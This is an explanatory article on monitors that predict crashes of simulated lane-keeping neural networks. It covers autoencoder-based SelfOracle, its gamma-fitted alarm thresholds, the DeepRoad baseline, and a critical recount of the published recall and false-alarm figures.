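# Predicting the failures of simulated lane-keeping neural networks with autoencoders and attention maps

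## What is a lane-keeping network, and when does it misbehave?

A lane-keeping network is a neural network that takes the picture from a car's front camera and returns a steering angle. It uses no map, hand-written rules about lane markings, or separate path-planning program. Engineers record a person driving, pair each camera frame with the person's steering at that moment, and train the network to reproduce the steering. This method is called behavioural cloning.

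Lane-keeping networks drive well on roads that resemble the recordings they were trained on. In other weather or on other roads, they can steer off the road, and the steering angle they output doesn't indicate that anything is wrong. Since about 2019, software-testing researchers have built monitors, which are separate programs that run beside the driving network and raise an alarm, ideally some seconds ahead, when they predict that the car will crash or leave the road. Some monitors check how well an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, can reproduce the current camera frame. Others look for anomalies in attention maps, which are images that mark the pixels that influence the steering most. Researchers have tested nearly all of these monitors on simulated cars, mostly in one simulator.

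### Learning to steer from recordings

Dean Pomerleau showed in 1989, with ALVINN, that a trained network could steer a car on public roads. In a later project for DARPA, the US defence research agency, a radio-controlled car named DAVE drove through an alley full of junk, averaging about 20 metres between crashes. NVIDIA returned to the idea in 2015, and *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the resulting system, DAVE-2. NVIDIA's later paper, *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), calls the same system PilotNet. Researchers who test driving networks have kept the name DAVE-2, and it is the usual driving network in monitor experiments.

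NVIDIA mounted three cameras behind the windscreen and read the driver's steering from the car's internal data bus. By late March 2016 the team had collected about 72 hours of driving, by day and night, in sun, fog, rain and snow. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in lane, sampled ten frames per second, and raised the share of curves so that the network would not be biased towards driving straight.

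Recordings of good human driving contain almost no pictures of a car in a bad position, so a network trained on them alone drifts slowly off the road without having learned how to get back. Bojarski and colleagues therefore added pictures from two side cameras, which show the road roughly as it would look from a car too far to the left or right, and used image transformations to produce further shifts and rotations. For each of these pictures, they replaced the driver's steering with a command that would bring the car back to its proper place within two seconds.

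Training then minimises the mean squared error. For *n* frames *x*ᵢ with recorded or corrected steering commands *y*ᵢ, and with *f* standing for the network, that is

(1/*n*) Σ (*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)².

Every frame counts separately in this sum, and no term in it refers to where the car ends up.

DAVE-2 has nine layers. A fixed normalisation layer rescales the pixel values. Five convolutional layers then slide small filters across the image to pick out features such as the edge of the road. The first three use 5×5 filters that move two pixels at a time, and the last two use 3×3 filters that move one. Three fully connected layers then reduce the features to a single number. The network has about 250,000 adjustable parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Some studies use different versions. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022), the main study of attention maps as warnings, uses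 one with five fully connected layers, and *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) reports 2.8 million parameters for its version.

The single number that the network outputs also differs between NVIDIA's original and the versions built for simulators. NVIDIA's network returns 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius in metres, because *r* becomes infinite on a straight road. The simulator versions return a value between −1 and +1, which represents a steering angle from −25 degrees (full left) to +25 degrees (full right), with 0 for straight ahead. The 25-degree limit comes from the simulated car's steering range, not the network's design.

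DAVE-2 steered about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also drove ten miles on a divided highway without human intervention.

### The simulator and the small car

Most monitor experiments run in the Udacity simulator, which the online education company Udacity built to teach students behavioural cloning. Udacity released the source code in February 2017, according to Campus Technology's *Udacity Releases Self-Driving Car Simulator Source Code* (2017). The simulator runs on the Unity game engine. In one mode a person drives while the program records images and steering, and in the other a network drives. The tracks are closed loops. Two come with the simulator, and *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019), which introduced the autoencoder monitor SelfOracle, added a third.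 The camera delivers roughly 10 to 13 frames a second. Stocco and Calzana give 30 miles per hour as the car's maximum speed, while the ThirdEye study treats it as a constant cruising speed. At that speed the car moves a little over a metre between frames.

The network only has to follow the road. It never has to respond to a braking car or a pedestrian stepping out, and a collision in these experiments means hitting something in the scenery.

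The recordings are also much shorter and less varied than NVIDIA's. Stocco and Calzana drove ten laps of each track in each direction and trained their driving networks on 41,546 images from the central camera. At 10 to 13 frames a second, that is about an hour of driving, all in the simulator's default conditions, whereas NVIDIA's 72 hours included snow. When a simulated DAVE-2 leaves the road in a snowstorm, part of the reason is that the experimenters left snow out of its training data to make the storm unfamiliar.

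Researchers usually use Donkey Car to move from simulation to a physical car. It is an open-source kit for a radio-controlled car at one-sixteenth scale, and it comes with a simulator, also built on Unity, that models the same car. Donkeycar's guide, *Donkey Simulator*, recommends using the simulator as virtual hardware to practise the cycle of driving, training and testing. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran the car without traffic on an indoor track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, at up to 1.4 metres a second, and rebuilt the track in the simulator from a photograph.

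### Why one wrong angle is not yet a misbehaviour

A network's steering error, measured as the difference from the angle a human chose, is a poor guide to whether the car stays on the road. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) found this in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, where they scored three public steering networks in two ways on the same 90 generated scenarios. Offline, they fed each network a fixed sequence of images and averaged its errors. Online, they let the network steer a car in PreScan, a commercial simulator, and measured how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane. They accepted an average error below 2.5 degrees offline and a deviation below about one metre online.

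The offline error and the car's driving led to different verdicts in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of the scenarios for the three networks. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the offline error was acceptable but the car went out of bounds. In one scenario the error stayed under one degree in every frame, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane.

The cause is a feedback loop between the car's steering and its camera images. In a moving car, a small steering error shifts the car, the next image is taken from the shifted position, and errors in the same direction add up, whereas the frames of a recorded video stay the same whatever the network outputs. At 30 kilometres an hour, a car covers 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds, and a heading 2.5 degrees off puts it a metre to the side by then. Ul Haq and colleagues derived their offline threshold from these figures. The threshold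 may well be lenient, since a wheel held 2.5 degrees off would curve the car's path and carry it more than a metre to the side, but they report that halving it does not change their conclusion.

An average error can also hide a short, large mistake. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compares two driving models with similar offline errors. One crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, and the other completed most of its trials.

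Stocco and Calzana raise the more basic objection that nobody knows the ideal steering angle on a new road. Even if someone did, there would be no principled threshold at which a deviation becomes an error, because a car can take the same bend acceptably in several ways. They therefore define a network as misbehaving in a test scenario if its outputs cause the system that contains it, here the whole car, to violate its requirements. Taken literally, this includes jerky steering and uncomfortable braking, but their experiments count only collisions and leaving the road, which the simulator can detect automatically by registering contact between the car and anything that is not road.

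Studies define failure differently. NVIDIA's test program counted an intervention whenever the simulated car was more than one metre off centre. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts crossing into the opposite lane as a failure on two-lane roads. Under the contact rule in the Udacity simulator, a car that weaves across the whole width of the tarmac has not failed. Detection rates from these studies therefore apply to fairly severe failures.

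### Why monitors train on normal driving only

Designers deliberately train these monitors only on nominal conditions, not on examples of crashes. Nominal conditions are those in which the driving network itself was trained, usually the simulator's sunny weather. If designers had a representative collection of the conditions that make the driving network fail, it would make more sense to use it to train a better driving network, and the remaining failures would again be ones nobody had foreseen. During a drive, the monitor scores how unusual each moment is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

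Such a monitor measures how unusual an input is, so its warnings are useful only to the extent that unusual inputs are also dangerous. In an example from Stocco and Calzana, light rain raised the monitor's score moderately, and the car stopped following the centre of the road but stayed on the track. Heavy rain at night pushed the score over the threshold, and the car drove off the track.

### Unfamiliar conditions and faulty networks

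A car can fail even when every part is in working order. The safety standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that come from "functional insufficiencies", meaning a specification or a performance that is not good enough for the situation. It excludes faults covered by the separate ISO 26262 series.

Stocco and colleagues take the two root causes in their ThirdEye experiments from the 2019 forerunner of this standard. "External unknown" conditions are inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution, in machine-learning terms), such as heavy snow for a network trained in sunshine. "Internal uncertain" conditions are defects of the network itself, caused by too little training data, a poor architecture or badly chosen training settings. Researchers imitate these defects with mutants, which are driving networks with a deliberately added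 fault. ISO organises its 2022 edition around a slightly different pair, "triggering conditions" and the insufficiencies they expose. This wording makes it easier to see that the causes overlap, since a network that fails in snow because it never trained on snow could go under either heading.

In a snowstorm the camera image is abnormal, so a black-box monitor, which has access only to the driving network's inputs and outputs, may be able to detect the problem. But a badly trained network may miss a bend in bright sunshine, on a frame just like thousands in the training set. Stocco and colleagues argue that black-box monitors cannot detect such failures, and that a white-box monitor, which also uses the network's internals, has a better chance.

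### How to score a monitor

Experimenters cut a drive into detection windows, short runs of consecutive frames that each count as one alarm or one silence. They then compare the alarms with what happened next. Suppose a test contains 20 windows that each precede a misbehaviour and 200 safe windows, with this outcome:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Window before a misbehaviour | 16 | 4 |
| Safe window | 24 | 176 |

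Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of misbehaviours that the monitor predicted, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of alarms that were followed by a misbehaviour, 16 of 40, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of safe windows with an alarm, 24 of 200, or 12%. The same 24 false alarms account for both the 40% precision and the 12% false positive rate, although the second figure sounds milder.

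The F3 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number:

F3 = 10*PR* / (9*P* + *R*).

Here that gives 3.2 / 4.4, or about 73%. Swapping the two values, to 80% precision and 40% recall, would lower the score to 42%. The ThirdEye study uses F3 because it gives recall more weight than precision, and a missed failure can kill while a false alarm annoys the driver. Because of this weighting, a monitor whose alarm never stops would still get an F3 score of 50% on this test, with 100% recall and 9% precision, even though it would give the driver no information.

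## How does an autoencoder turn camera images into a warning?

Stocco, Calzana, Michael Weiss and Paolo Tonella built SelfOracle, a monitor that uses only the camera images, not the steering angle. Its score measures how badly an autoencoder copies each new frame. Most of the method is deciding how high that score must be to raise an alarm.

### Copying a frame through a bottleneck

An autoencoder has an encoder, which reduces an image to a short list of numbers called the code, and a decoder, which rebuilds an image of the original size from the code alone. The autoencoder for road images in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) reduces 9,600 grey values to 16 numbers.

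To produce a usable copy from so little information, the network has to rely on what its training images have in common, such as where the road lies and what the verge looks like. A snowstorm disrupts these patterns, so the copy comes out wrong. The bottleneck has to be tight, because with a long enough code the network could pass the pixels through and copy snowy images as accurately as sunny ones.

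Stocco and Calzana trained their autoencoders on the same sunny laps as the driving networks. They added the images from the two side cameras, for a total of 124,638 images, and altered 60% of the inputs by flipping or shifting them, adding shadows or changing the brightness.

The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the image *x* and its copy *x*′. For an image *W* pixels wide and *H* pixels high with *C* colour channels, it is

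d(*x*, *x*′) = (1/*WHC*) Σ (*x*[*c*][*i*, *j*] − *x*′[*c*][*i*, *j*])²,

where the sum runs over every pixel position (*i*, *j*) and every channel *c*. Each pixel has the same weight, whether it shows the edge of the road or a cloud.

### Five ways to rebuild a frame

Stocco and Calzana compared four autoencoders and one sequence predictor. The simple autoencoder has a single hidden layer, which holds the code. The deep autoencoder has five fully connected layers. The convolutional autoencoder alternates between filters and pooling layers. The filters slide across the image, and the pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small patch. The filters preserve the layout of the image and train faster than fully connected layers.

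The variational autoencoder encodes each image as a probability distribution instead of a fixed code. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*. The network then draws a value *z* = *μ* + *σr*, where *r* is a random number from the standard normal distribution, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the drawn values. Training adds a penalty of ½(*μ*² + *σ*² − 1 − log *σ*²) for each number in the code. The penalty is zero when the distribution is standard normal (*μ* = 0, *σ* = 1) and grows as the distribution moves away from it. This makes the encoder less likely to place each training image in its own isolated region of the code space, so similar codes tend to produce similar images.

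The sequence predictor takes several preceding frames, say frames 1 to 3, and predicts frame 4 without receiving it as input. It has two LSTM layers (long short-term memory, a design that carries a memory from one time step to the next) and one convolutional layer. The reconstruction error is the difference between the predicted frame and the real one.

Each of the five produces one number per frame, and the rest of the method is the same. The simple and variational autoencoders predicted the most failures.

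### From errors to a threshold

After training, the designers run the autoencoder over the nominal images and collect the errors *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ. They then choose a false-alarm setting *ε*, such as 5%, and look for the threshold *θ* that only this share of nominal errors should exceed.

Stocco and Calzana fit a smooth curve to the errors instead of simply sorting them and reading off the 95th percentile, because very large errors are rare in nominal data. For any threshold above the largest error in that data, a raw count would put the false-alarm rate at exactly zero.

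Their curve is the gamma distribution, a family of skewed curves for quantities that are always positive. Its density is

f(*e*) = *β*^*α* · *e*^(*α*−1) · exp(−*βe*) / Γ(*α*),

where *α* is the shape, *β* is the rate, and Γ(*α*), the gamma function, makes the total probability equal one. The mean is *α*/*β* and the standard deviation is √*α*/*β*.

Maximum likelihood picks the *α* and *β* that make the observed errors most probable. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to *β* to zero gives *β* = *α*/ē, where ē is the mean error. Putting this back into the other equation leaves

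log *α* − ψ(*α*) = log ē − (mean of log *e*),

where ψ is the slope of log Γ. The right-hand side is zero if all the errors are equal and grows as they spread out, and a larger value gives a smaller shape. No formula solves this equation for *α*, but Newton's method, which improves a guess step by step, converges on the answer quickly.

The paper defines *β* as a rate in the density but estimates it as ē/*α*, which is the scale, or one over the rate. For the variational autoencoder on the DAVE-2 data, the published fit has a shape of 15 and a *β* of 392. This *β* only makes sense as a rate, because as a scale it would give a mean error of 5,880, whereas the errors in the published histogram stay below about 0.12.

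With the rate convention, the mean error is 15/392, or about 0.038, and the standard deviation is about 0.010. The thresholds follow from the upper tail of the curve:

| False-alarm setting | Threshold | Threshold divided by mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 0.065 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.076 | 2.0 |

The square root of the mean squared error gives the typical error of a pixel. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, as errors of this size suggest, a mean squared error of 0.038 means a typical pixel in a normal copy is off by about 20% of the full range. At the 5% threshold, it is off by about 24%. So the copies are rough even in good weather, and the alarm depends on them getting somewhat rougher.

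A threshold also works only for the trained autoencoder it was set for. For the drive through light rain and then heavy rain at night, Stocco and Calzana show sample errors of 0.0137, 0.0267 and 0.0588 against a threshold of 0.025. That threshold is below the average nominal error in the gamma example.

### Averaging, then the alarm

An autoencoder needs about 3 milliseconds per image, and a new frame arrives only every 77 to 100 milliseconds, so the monitor easily keeps up with the car. It does not react to each frame separately, since one odd frame rarely matters to the driving. Instead it averages the last *k* errors,

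*s*ₜ = (*e*ₜ + *e*ₜ₋₁ + … + *e*ₜ₋ₖ₊₁) / *k*,

and raises the alarm when *s*ₜ reaches *θ*.

If *k* is 4 and the nominal error is 0.038, one bad frame with an error of 0.09 raises the average to 0.051, which is below both thresholds. Two such frames raise it to 0.064, enough for an alarm at the 5% setting but just short of one at the 1% setting. Stocco and Calzana report that *k* made little difference between 4 and 15 frames (roughly a third of a second to a second and a half).

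On a real car, the alarm would hand control to the driver or trigger an automatic manoeuvre to a safe state. In the experiments, the researchers recorded the drives first and scored the frames afterwards, so no alarm changed what the car did.

### How far the gamma curve can be trusted

Stocco and Calzana justify the gamma curve by assuming that each pixel's error follows a normal distribution with mean zero and its own variance. Their preprint calls this normal-error assumption a "reasonable approximation". They argue that the sum of the squared errors therefore follows a gamma distribution. This is exactly true only if the pixel errors are independent and have the same variance, although a gamma curve is often a decent approximation when the variances differ. Independence is the less realistic assumption, because an autoencoder that puts the road edge in slightly the wrong place gets a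 whole strip of neighbouring pixels wrong at once.

The fitted shape is much smaller than the assumptions imply. With *N* independent errors of equal variance, the shape would be *N*/2. The driving networks take images of 66 × 200 pixels in three colours, or 39,600 values, so the shape should be near 19,800 and the error should vary by less than 1% from frame to frame. The fitted shape of 15 corresponds to only 30 independent values and a variation of about 26%. Most of the variation must therefore come from something that affects the whole frame, probably the stretch of track, since some scenery is harder to copy.

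The curve is better understood as an empirical description that happens to fit, and it fits well at the 5% setting. In nominal test drives, the variational autoencoder raised a false alarm in 4.6% of detection windows at that setting and in 0.2% at the 1% setting. Neither rate directly tests the curve, because the designers fit it to single frames, while the monitor applies the threshold to averages. Averages vary less than single frames, but they can exceed the threshold at many points in a 30-frame window.

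The curve also may not have been needed. At a 1% setting, about 1,250 of the 124,638 training images lie above the threshold, enough to read the percentile directly from the data. The curve matters at settings such as 0.01%, which the paper mentions as an example, where only about 12 images would lie above the threshold. But that leaves almost no data to check the curve against, and Stocco and Calzana found that below 1% the monitor raised hardly any alarms, true or false.

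### An unfamiliar image is not a steering error

Chen and colleagues state that their detector does not judge whether the steering output is correct, since a network may steer correctly on an image unlike its training data. SelfOracle does not judge this either, so it can raise a false alarm when the network steers correctly on an unfamiliar image, or miss a failure on a familiar one.

An image can be unfamiliar even when the steering is fine. Suppose the scenery above the road fills 40% of the frame, and an unusual sky makes the copy of that part wrong by an extra quarter of the brightness range. This raises the error of an average frame by 0.025, from 0.038 to 0.063, which is past the 5% threshold, although the road looks exactly as it did in training. Squared error also barely distinguishes a change in brightness from noise. Chen and colleagues made one copy of a road image brighter and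 added random noise to another, and the squared differences from the original were nearly the same, 90.6 and 91.7. An index that compares local structure, on which 1 means identical, gave 0.98 for the brightened image and 0.64 for the noisy one. Convolutional networks usually cope better with a change in brightness than with noise, so the two images should not be treated as equally worrying.

Mildly bad weather has the same effect in the simulator. The variational autoencoder's false positive rate rose from about 5% in normal conditions to 12% in altered weather, and Stocco and Calzana attribute the rise to rain, fog and snow too light to make the car fail.

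The steering can also be wrong on a familiar image, as when a badly trained network misses a bend in sunshine. If the driving network were replaced with one whose weights are random, the steering angle would be meaningless, but the reconstruction error would be exactly the same, because the autoencoder has no connection to the driving network. The reconstruction error can also change little when small details that matter for steering are reconstructed badly. A road edge that covers 2% of the frame and comes out wrong by half the brightness range adds only 0.005 to the error, or half a standard deviation.

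Bad steering may also raise the reconstruction error, because it soon takes the camera somewhere unusual. But the car is already leaving its lane by then, so the warning comes late. Training the autoencoder on side-camera images probably delays the warning further, since it should then reconstruct the view from a drifting car fairly well.

### Where the idea came from

Autoencoders had been used as novelty detectors for more than twenty years before SelfOracle. According to *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021), a 1995 paper by Japkowicz and colleagues introduced the basic principle of training an autoencoder on known examples and treating a new example as suspect if its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

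Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, applied the principle to a model race car that steers by camera. A neural network predicted collisions from the images, and an autoencoder trained on the same images checked whether each new one was familiar. Chen and colleagues describe the threshold as the 99th percentile of the training errors, with no fitted curve. When an image's error exceeded the threshold, the car stopped relying on the network and switched to a cautious driving rule. In familiar surroundings, it drove 50% faster than it did with the cautious rule alone.

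Under this arrangement, the difference between unfamiliar and dangerous matters much less. If an image is strange but harmless, the robot merely slows down, and it can use the new images as training data. Richter's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, describes starting such a robot with no training and letting it learn new kinds of surroundings as it goes. A monitor that has to predict crashes, and that interrupts a human driver each time it is wrong, can tolerate fewer such errors. According to Chen and colleagues, Richter and Roy also expected trouble with more varied scenes, because the hallways in which their robot drove were highly regular.

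Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection*, combined the two networks into one. They recorded about four hours of driving around Boston in a Toyota Prius and trained a variational autoencoder to compress each image from 39,600 values to 25. One is the steering command, which the network learns from the human driver. The other 24 encode whatever helps rebuild the image, and some came to represent things like lane markings, other vehicles and snow. The network steered a little worse than an ordinary network of almost the same design, with a validation loss of 4.4 against 3.8.

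Their novelty score also differs from SelfOracle's. For each image they draw 20 random codes, decode all of them, and compute the mean and the standard deviation of every rebuilt pixel. The score is the average over all pixels of

|actual pixel − mean rebuilt pixel| / standard deviation of the rebuilt pixel.

The monitor gives less weight to copying errors in areas where the decoder's copies already vary a lot, such as around other vehicles, on the distant horizon and in roadside snow. The warning threshold is the 95th percentile of the training scores. After training only on daytime images, the monitor flagged 97% of night-time frames and every frame from a camera with a white-balance fault.

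Day and night images are easy to tell apart, and Amini and colleagues scored recorded frames, so the 97% is not a rate of predicted crashes. Their steering results are more relevant to predicting when the car will go wrong. The network also outputs an uncertainty for the steering angle, which averaged 0.017 on the images with the worst steering errors and 0.00093 on those with the smallest, about eighteen times less. Most of the worst cases were views with the car at a steep angle to the road, which were rare in the training data. A separate autoencoder has no such output, because it never computes a steering angle. However, the steering network must also serve as the encoder, so engineers cannot add this monitor to a finished DAVE-2 without retraining it, whereas they can run SelfOracle beside any network that steers from camera images.

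## How many failures did the first autoencoder monitor, SelfOracle, predict?

SelfOracle's best autoencoder, the variational one, raised an alarm before 405 (77%) of the 526 failures on which Stocco and Calzana scored it, along with 1,027 false alarms. Other researchers tend to cite only the 77%, but that figure depends heavily on how the experimenters made the car fail and which alarms they counted.

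### Seventy-two drives in changing weather

Stocco and Calzana trained three driving networks, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur, which they chose because the designs were public and earlier testing studies had used them. Epoch is a simple network with three convolutional layers. Chauffeur extracts features from each image and passes those of the last 100 frames to a recurrent network, which predicts the steering. According to the conference paper, they trained the networks on all 124,638 images from the three cameras, but according to the preprint, they used only the 41,546 from the central camera. All three networks could drive several laps of each track in sunshine without crashing or leaving the road.

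Each of the three networks then drove two laps of each of three tracks, called Lake, Jungle and Mountain, under eight conditions. The normal condition was the sunny weather of the training laps. Four others added a day-night cycle, rain, fog or snow, and the last three combined the day-night cycle with rain, fog or snow. This made 72 simulations, nine of them in normal weather.

The Udacity simulator had no bad weather, so the researchers wrote an extension that surrounds the moving car with particles. Rain ranges from 100 to 10,000 particles a second, fog from 100 to 2,000 and snow from 100 to 800. The intensity varies smoothly between the lightest and heaviest settings on a 60-second loop, and a simulated day also lasts 60 seconds. The tracks are short and the car is slow, so over two laps it drives the same stretch of road in different light and weather. Every weather drive therefore includes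 periods mild enough for the car to handle.

When the car hit something or left the road, the simulator logged a failure and put the car back at the next waypoint, an invisible marker on the track. One drive could therefore contain many failures, and the researchers recorded 765 in all. The 63 drives in altered conditions produced 656,160 images, roughly 14 to 18 hours of driving. The networks drove their laps in sunshine without failing, which suggests that all the failures happened in those 63 drives. If so, the car failed about once every 66 to 86 seconds.

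### Which alarms count as predictions

Stocco and Calzana cut the recorded drives into 30-frame windows, about three seconds each, and labelled them by their distance from a failure:

| Frames relative to a failure | How they are scored |
|---|---|
| 80 to 51 before | One pre-failure window: an alarm is a correct prediction, silence is a miss |
| 50 to 1 before | Reaction time, not scored |
| 1 to 60 after | Recovery, not scored |
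| All others | Safe windows: an alarm is a false alarm |

The 50 frames of reaction time last about four to five seconds, in which a car at 30 miles per hour covers 50 to 70 metres. A driver or a backup system would need that time to act. An alarm that starts only in those last 50 frames does not count, so the test is stricter than counting any alarm before the crash.

The labelling also leaves out some failures. A pre-failure window can't overlap the recovery period of the previous failure, so a failure gets a window only if it comes at least 141 frames, or 11 to 14 seconds, after the previous one. This probably explains why the results cover 526 failures and not 765, although the researchers don't comment on the difference. It's hard to know whether including the other 239 would have raised or lowered the recall. Failures in quick succession probably happened in the worst weather, where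 the monitor was most likely to raise an alarm.

### The totals

The threshold comes from the gamma curve that the researchers fitted to the errors in normal driving. These are the totals over all three driving networks at the 5% false-alarm setting:

| Monitor | Recall | Precision | False positive rate, altered conditions | False positive rate, normal conditions | Area under precision-recall curve |
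|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 77.0% | 28.3% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 0.320 |
| Simple autoencoder | 72.4% | 29.8% | 10.6% | 5.2% | 0.312 |
| Deep autoencoder | 55.9% | 30.2% | 6.1% | 4.5% | 0.301 |
| LSTM sequence predictor | 9.8% | 31.5% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.329 |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 3.6% | 19.4% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 0.255 |
| DeepRoad (baseline) | 32.7% | 12.1% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 0.159 |

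At the 1% setting the threshold is higher, and every monitor predicts fewer failures:

| Monitor | Recall | Precision | False positive rate, altered conditions | False positive rate, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 55.9% | 32.2% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 59.7% | 34.4% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Deep autoencoder | 11.0% | 24.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| LSTM sequence predictor | 3.5% | 32.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
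| Convolutional autoencoder | 0% | – | 0% | 0% |
| DeepRoad (baseline) | 20.9% | 10.8% | 6.3% | 4.0% |

Moving the variational autoencoder from the 5% to the 1% setting reduced false alarms by 408 and correct predictions by 111. Even at the stricter setting, about two in three of its alarms were false.

The simple autoencoder does about as well as the variational one. It predicted 24 fewer failures at the 5% setting and 20 more at the 1% setting. Stocco and Calzana report a single result for each design, so differences of this size could easily come from chance in training. The deep autoencoder is more sensitive to the setting. Its recall drops from 56% at the 5% setting to 11% at the 1% setting, so most of the failures it predicted at 5% must have had scores between the two thresholds.

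The LSTM has the largest area under the precision-recall curve but predicted only 50 failures at the 5% setting, because its threshold was too high. The area summarises precision and recall over every possible threshold, so it depends only on whether the monitor tends to give pre-failure windows higher scores than safe ones. A monitor that scored windows at random would get an area of a few hundredths, since only about 3% of the windows precede a failure. The LSTM ranks the windows as well as the variational autoencoder does, but it never raised a false alarm in normal driving, at a setting that should have allowed a rate of about 5%. With a lower threshold it would have predicted many more failures but also raised more false alarms. A designer who has only normal driving to learn from wouldn't know how far to lower it.

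Strangely, the convolutional autoencoder raised alarms in 2.2% of safe windows in sunshine but only 0.5% in altered conditions. Darkness and fog remove detail from an image, so a network that builds images out of local patches may copy a dark or foggy road more accurately than a sunny one. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, it would be a serious weakness in a monitor that relies on poor copies to raise alarms.

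Results also differ between the driving networks. For the variational autoencoder at the 5% setting:

| Driving network | Scored failures | Predicted | False alarms | False alarms per correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 196 | 149 (76%) | 304 | 2.0 |
| Epoch | 209 | 158 (76%) | 331 | 2.1 |
| Chauffeur | 121 | 98 (81%) | 392 | 4.0 |

The monitor was least precise on Chauffeur, the network that failed least often. The autoencoder reacts only to the weather, so when a network drives safely through more of the bad weather, a larger share of the alarms are false.

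### How the scoring counts false alarms

The published false positive rate of 12% leaves out many false alarms, so the alarm was on in more than 12% of the safe windows. Stocco and Calzana count only the first window in each run of false alarms, because they assume that the first alarm immediately starts a "self-healing" system, such as a handover to the driver, and that further alarms make no difference while it runs.

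Many windows were dropped. At the 1% setting, the convolutional autoencoder raised no alarms in altered conditions, so none of its windows could be dropped, and it has 16,242 safe windows. The variational autoencoder at the 5% setting has only 8,649. If the 7,593 missing windows all contained alarms, as the rule implies, adding the 1,027 remaining windows with alarms means the alarm was on in 8,620 of 16,242 safe windows, or 53%. The same calculation for the variational autoencoder at the 1% setting gives 31%.

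The published area under the variational autoencoder's ROC curve, 0.924, doesn't fit this estimate. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. If it passes through a recall of 77% at a false positive rate of 53%, the area under it can't exceed 0.88. Either the researchers also calculated this area after dropping windows, or they dropped some windows that had no alarm.

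Suppose rain sets off the alarm 30 seconds before a crash and the alarm stays on. At ten frames a second, seven safe windows fit between the start of the alarm and the pre-failure window. The scoring counts the seven safe windows as one false alarm and the pre-failure window as one correct prediction, which gives a precision of 50%. If every window counted, the precision would be 12.5%.

Counting a long alarm once is reasonable if a person takes over at the first warning and keeps control until the weather clears. But nobody took over in these recordings, and the researchers didn't apply the same assumption to the failures. If a driver had taken control 30 seconds before a crash, the crash probably wouldn't have happened. The researchers therefore counted failures as predicted even when the alarm had already been sounding, and their experiment can't show how many of those failures an intervention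 would have prevented.

### DeepRoad, the baseline

Stocco and Calzana compared SelfOracle with one existing technique, the input check in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *DeepRoad* (2018). Like SelfOracle, it checks whether an image resembles the training data, but it doesn't rebuild the image. It passes the image through VGGNet, a network already trained to classify photographs, and extracts content and style features. The content features are the outputs of one layer, and the style features are the correlations between the outputs of a layer's filters, which capture texture. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then compresses these features to three numbers, so each image becomes a point in three-dimensional space. The check measures the distances from the new image to a sample of training images, averages the smallest 100, and rejects the image if the average is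 above a threshold.

DeepRoad tested the check on real road footage, using 600 images each of sunny, rainy and snowy weather. At a threshold of 2.5, the check rejected all the rainy images and 85% of the snowy ones, but also 21% of the sunny ones. The rainy and snowy images came from YouTube videos of hard rain and heavy snow, so they were much further from the training data than light rain in a simulator would be. The test also measured only how well the check told weather conditions apart, and involved no car that could crash.

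On the SelfOracle drives, DeepRoad predicted 33% of the failures at the 5% setting and 21% at the 1% setting. It took about 45 milliseconds per image, compared with 3 for an autoencoder, and its running time grows with the number of training images. Stocco and Calzana had no access to the original code, so they wrote their own version and couldn't check it against the original. Their version used 3,000 training images instead of 600 and the 500 smallest distances instead of 100.

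The researchers call the two techniques' false positive rates comparable, at 12% for the variational autoencoder and 10% for DeepRoad. Adding back the dropped windows raises these to about 53% and 28%, so the autoencoder's higher recall may come partly from its alarm being on for longer. The autoencoder was probably still the better monitor, because DeepRoad had a precision of 12% and a smaller area under the precision-recall curve (0.159 against 0.320), but it is hard to say by how much.

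### Where the 1% false alarm rate came from

The first versions of the study understated the false alarm rate that went with the 77%. In the introduction to a technical report of August 2019, Stocco and Calzana wrote that SelfOracle anticipates 77% of failures with a false alarm rate of 1% in nominal driving. Their October 2019 preprint has the same sentence. However, the preprint's results show 77% recall at the 5% setting, where the false positive rate in normal conditions was 4.6%. At the 1% setting, recall was 56% and the false positive rate was 0.2%.

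The 2020 conference version drops the sentence. Its abstract and introduction give the 77% without a false alarm rate, and its results section pairs it with the 11 to 12% measured in altered conditions. The researchers also removed a claim that SelfOracle outperformed DeepRoad by a factor of almost three. At the 5% setting, the totals give a factor of 2.4. Only the simple autoencoder at the 1% setting comes close to three, with 314 predictions to DeepRoad's 110.

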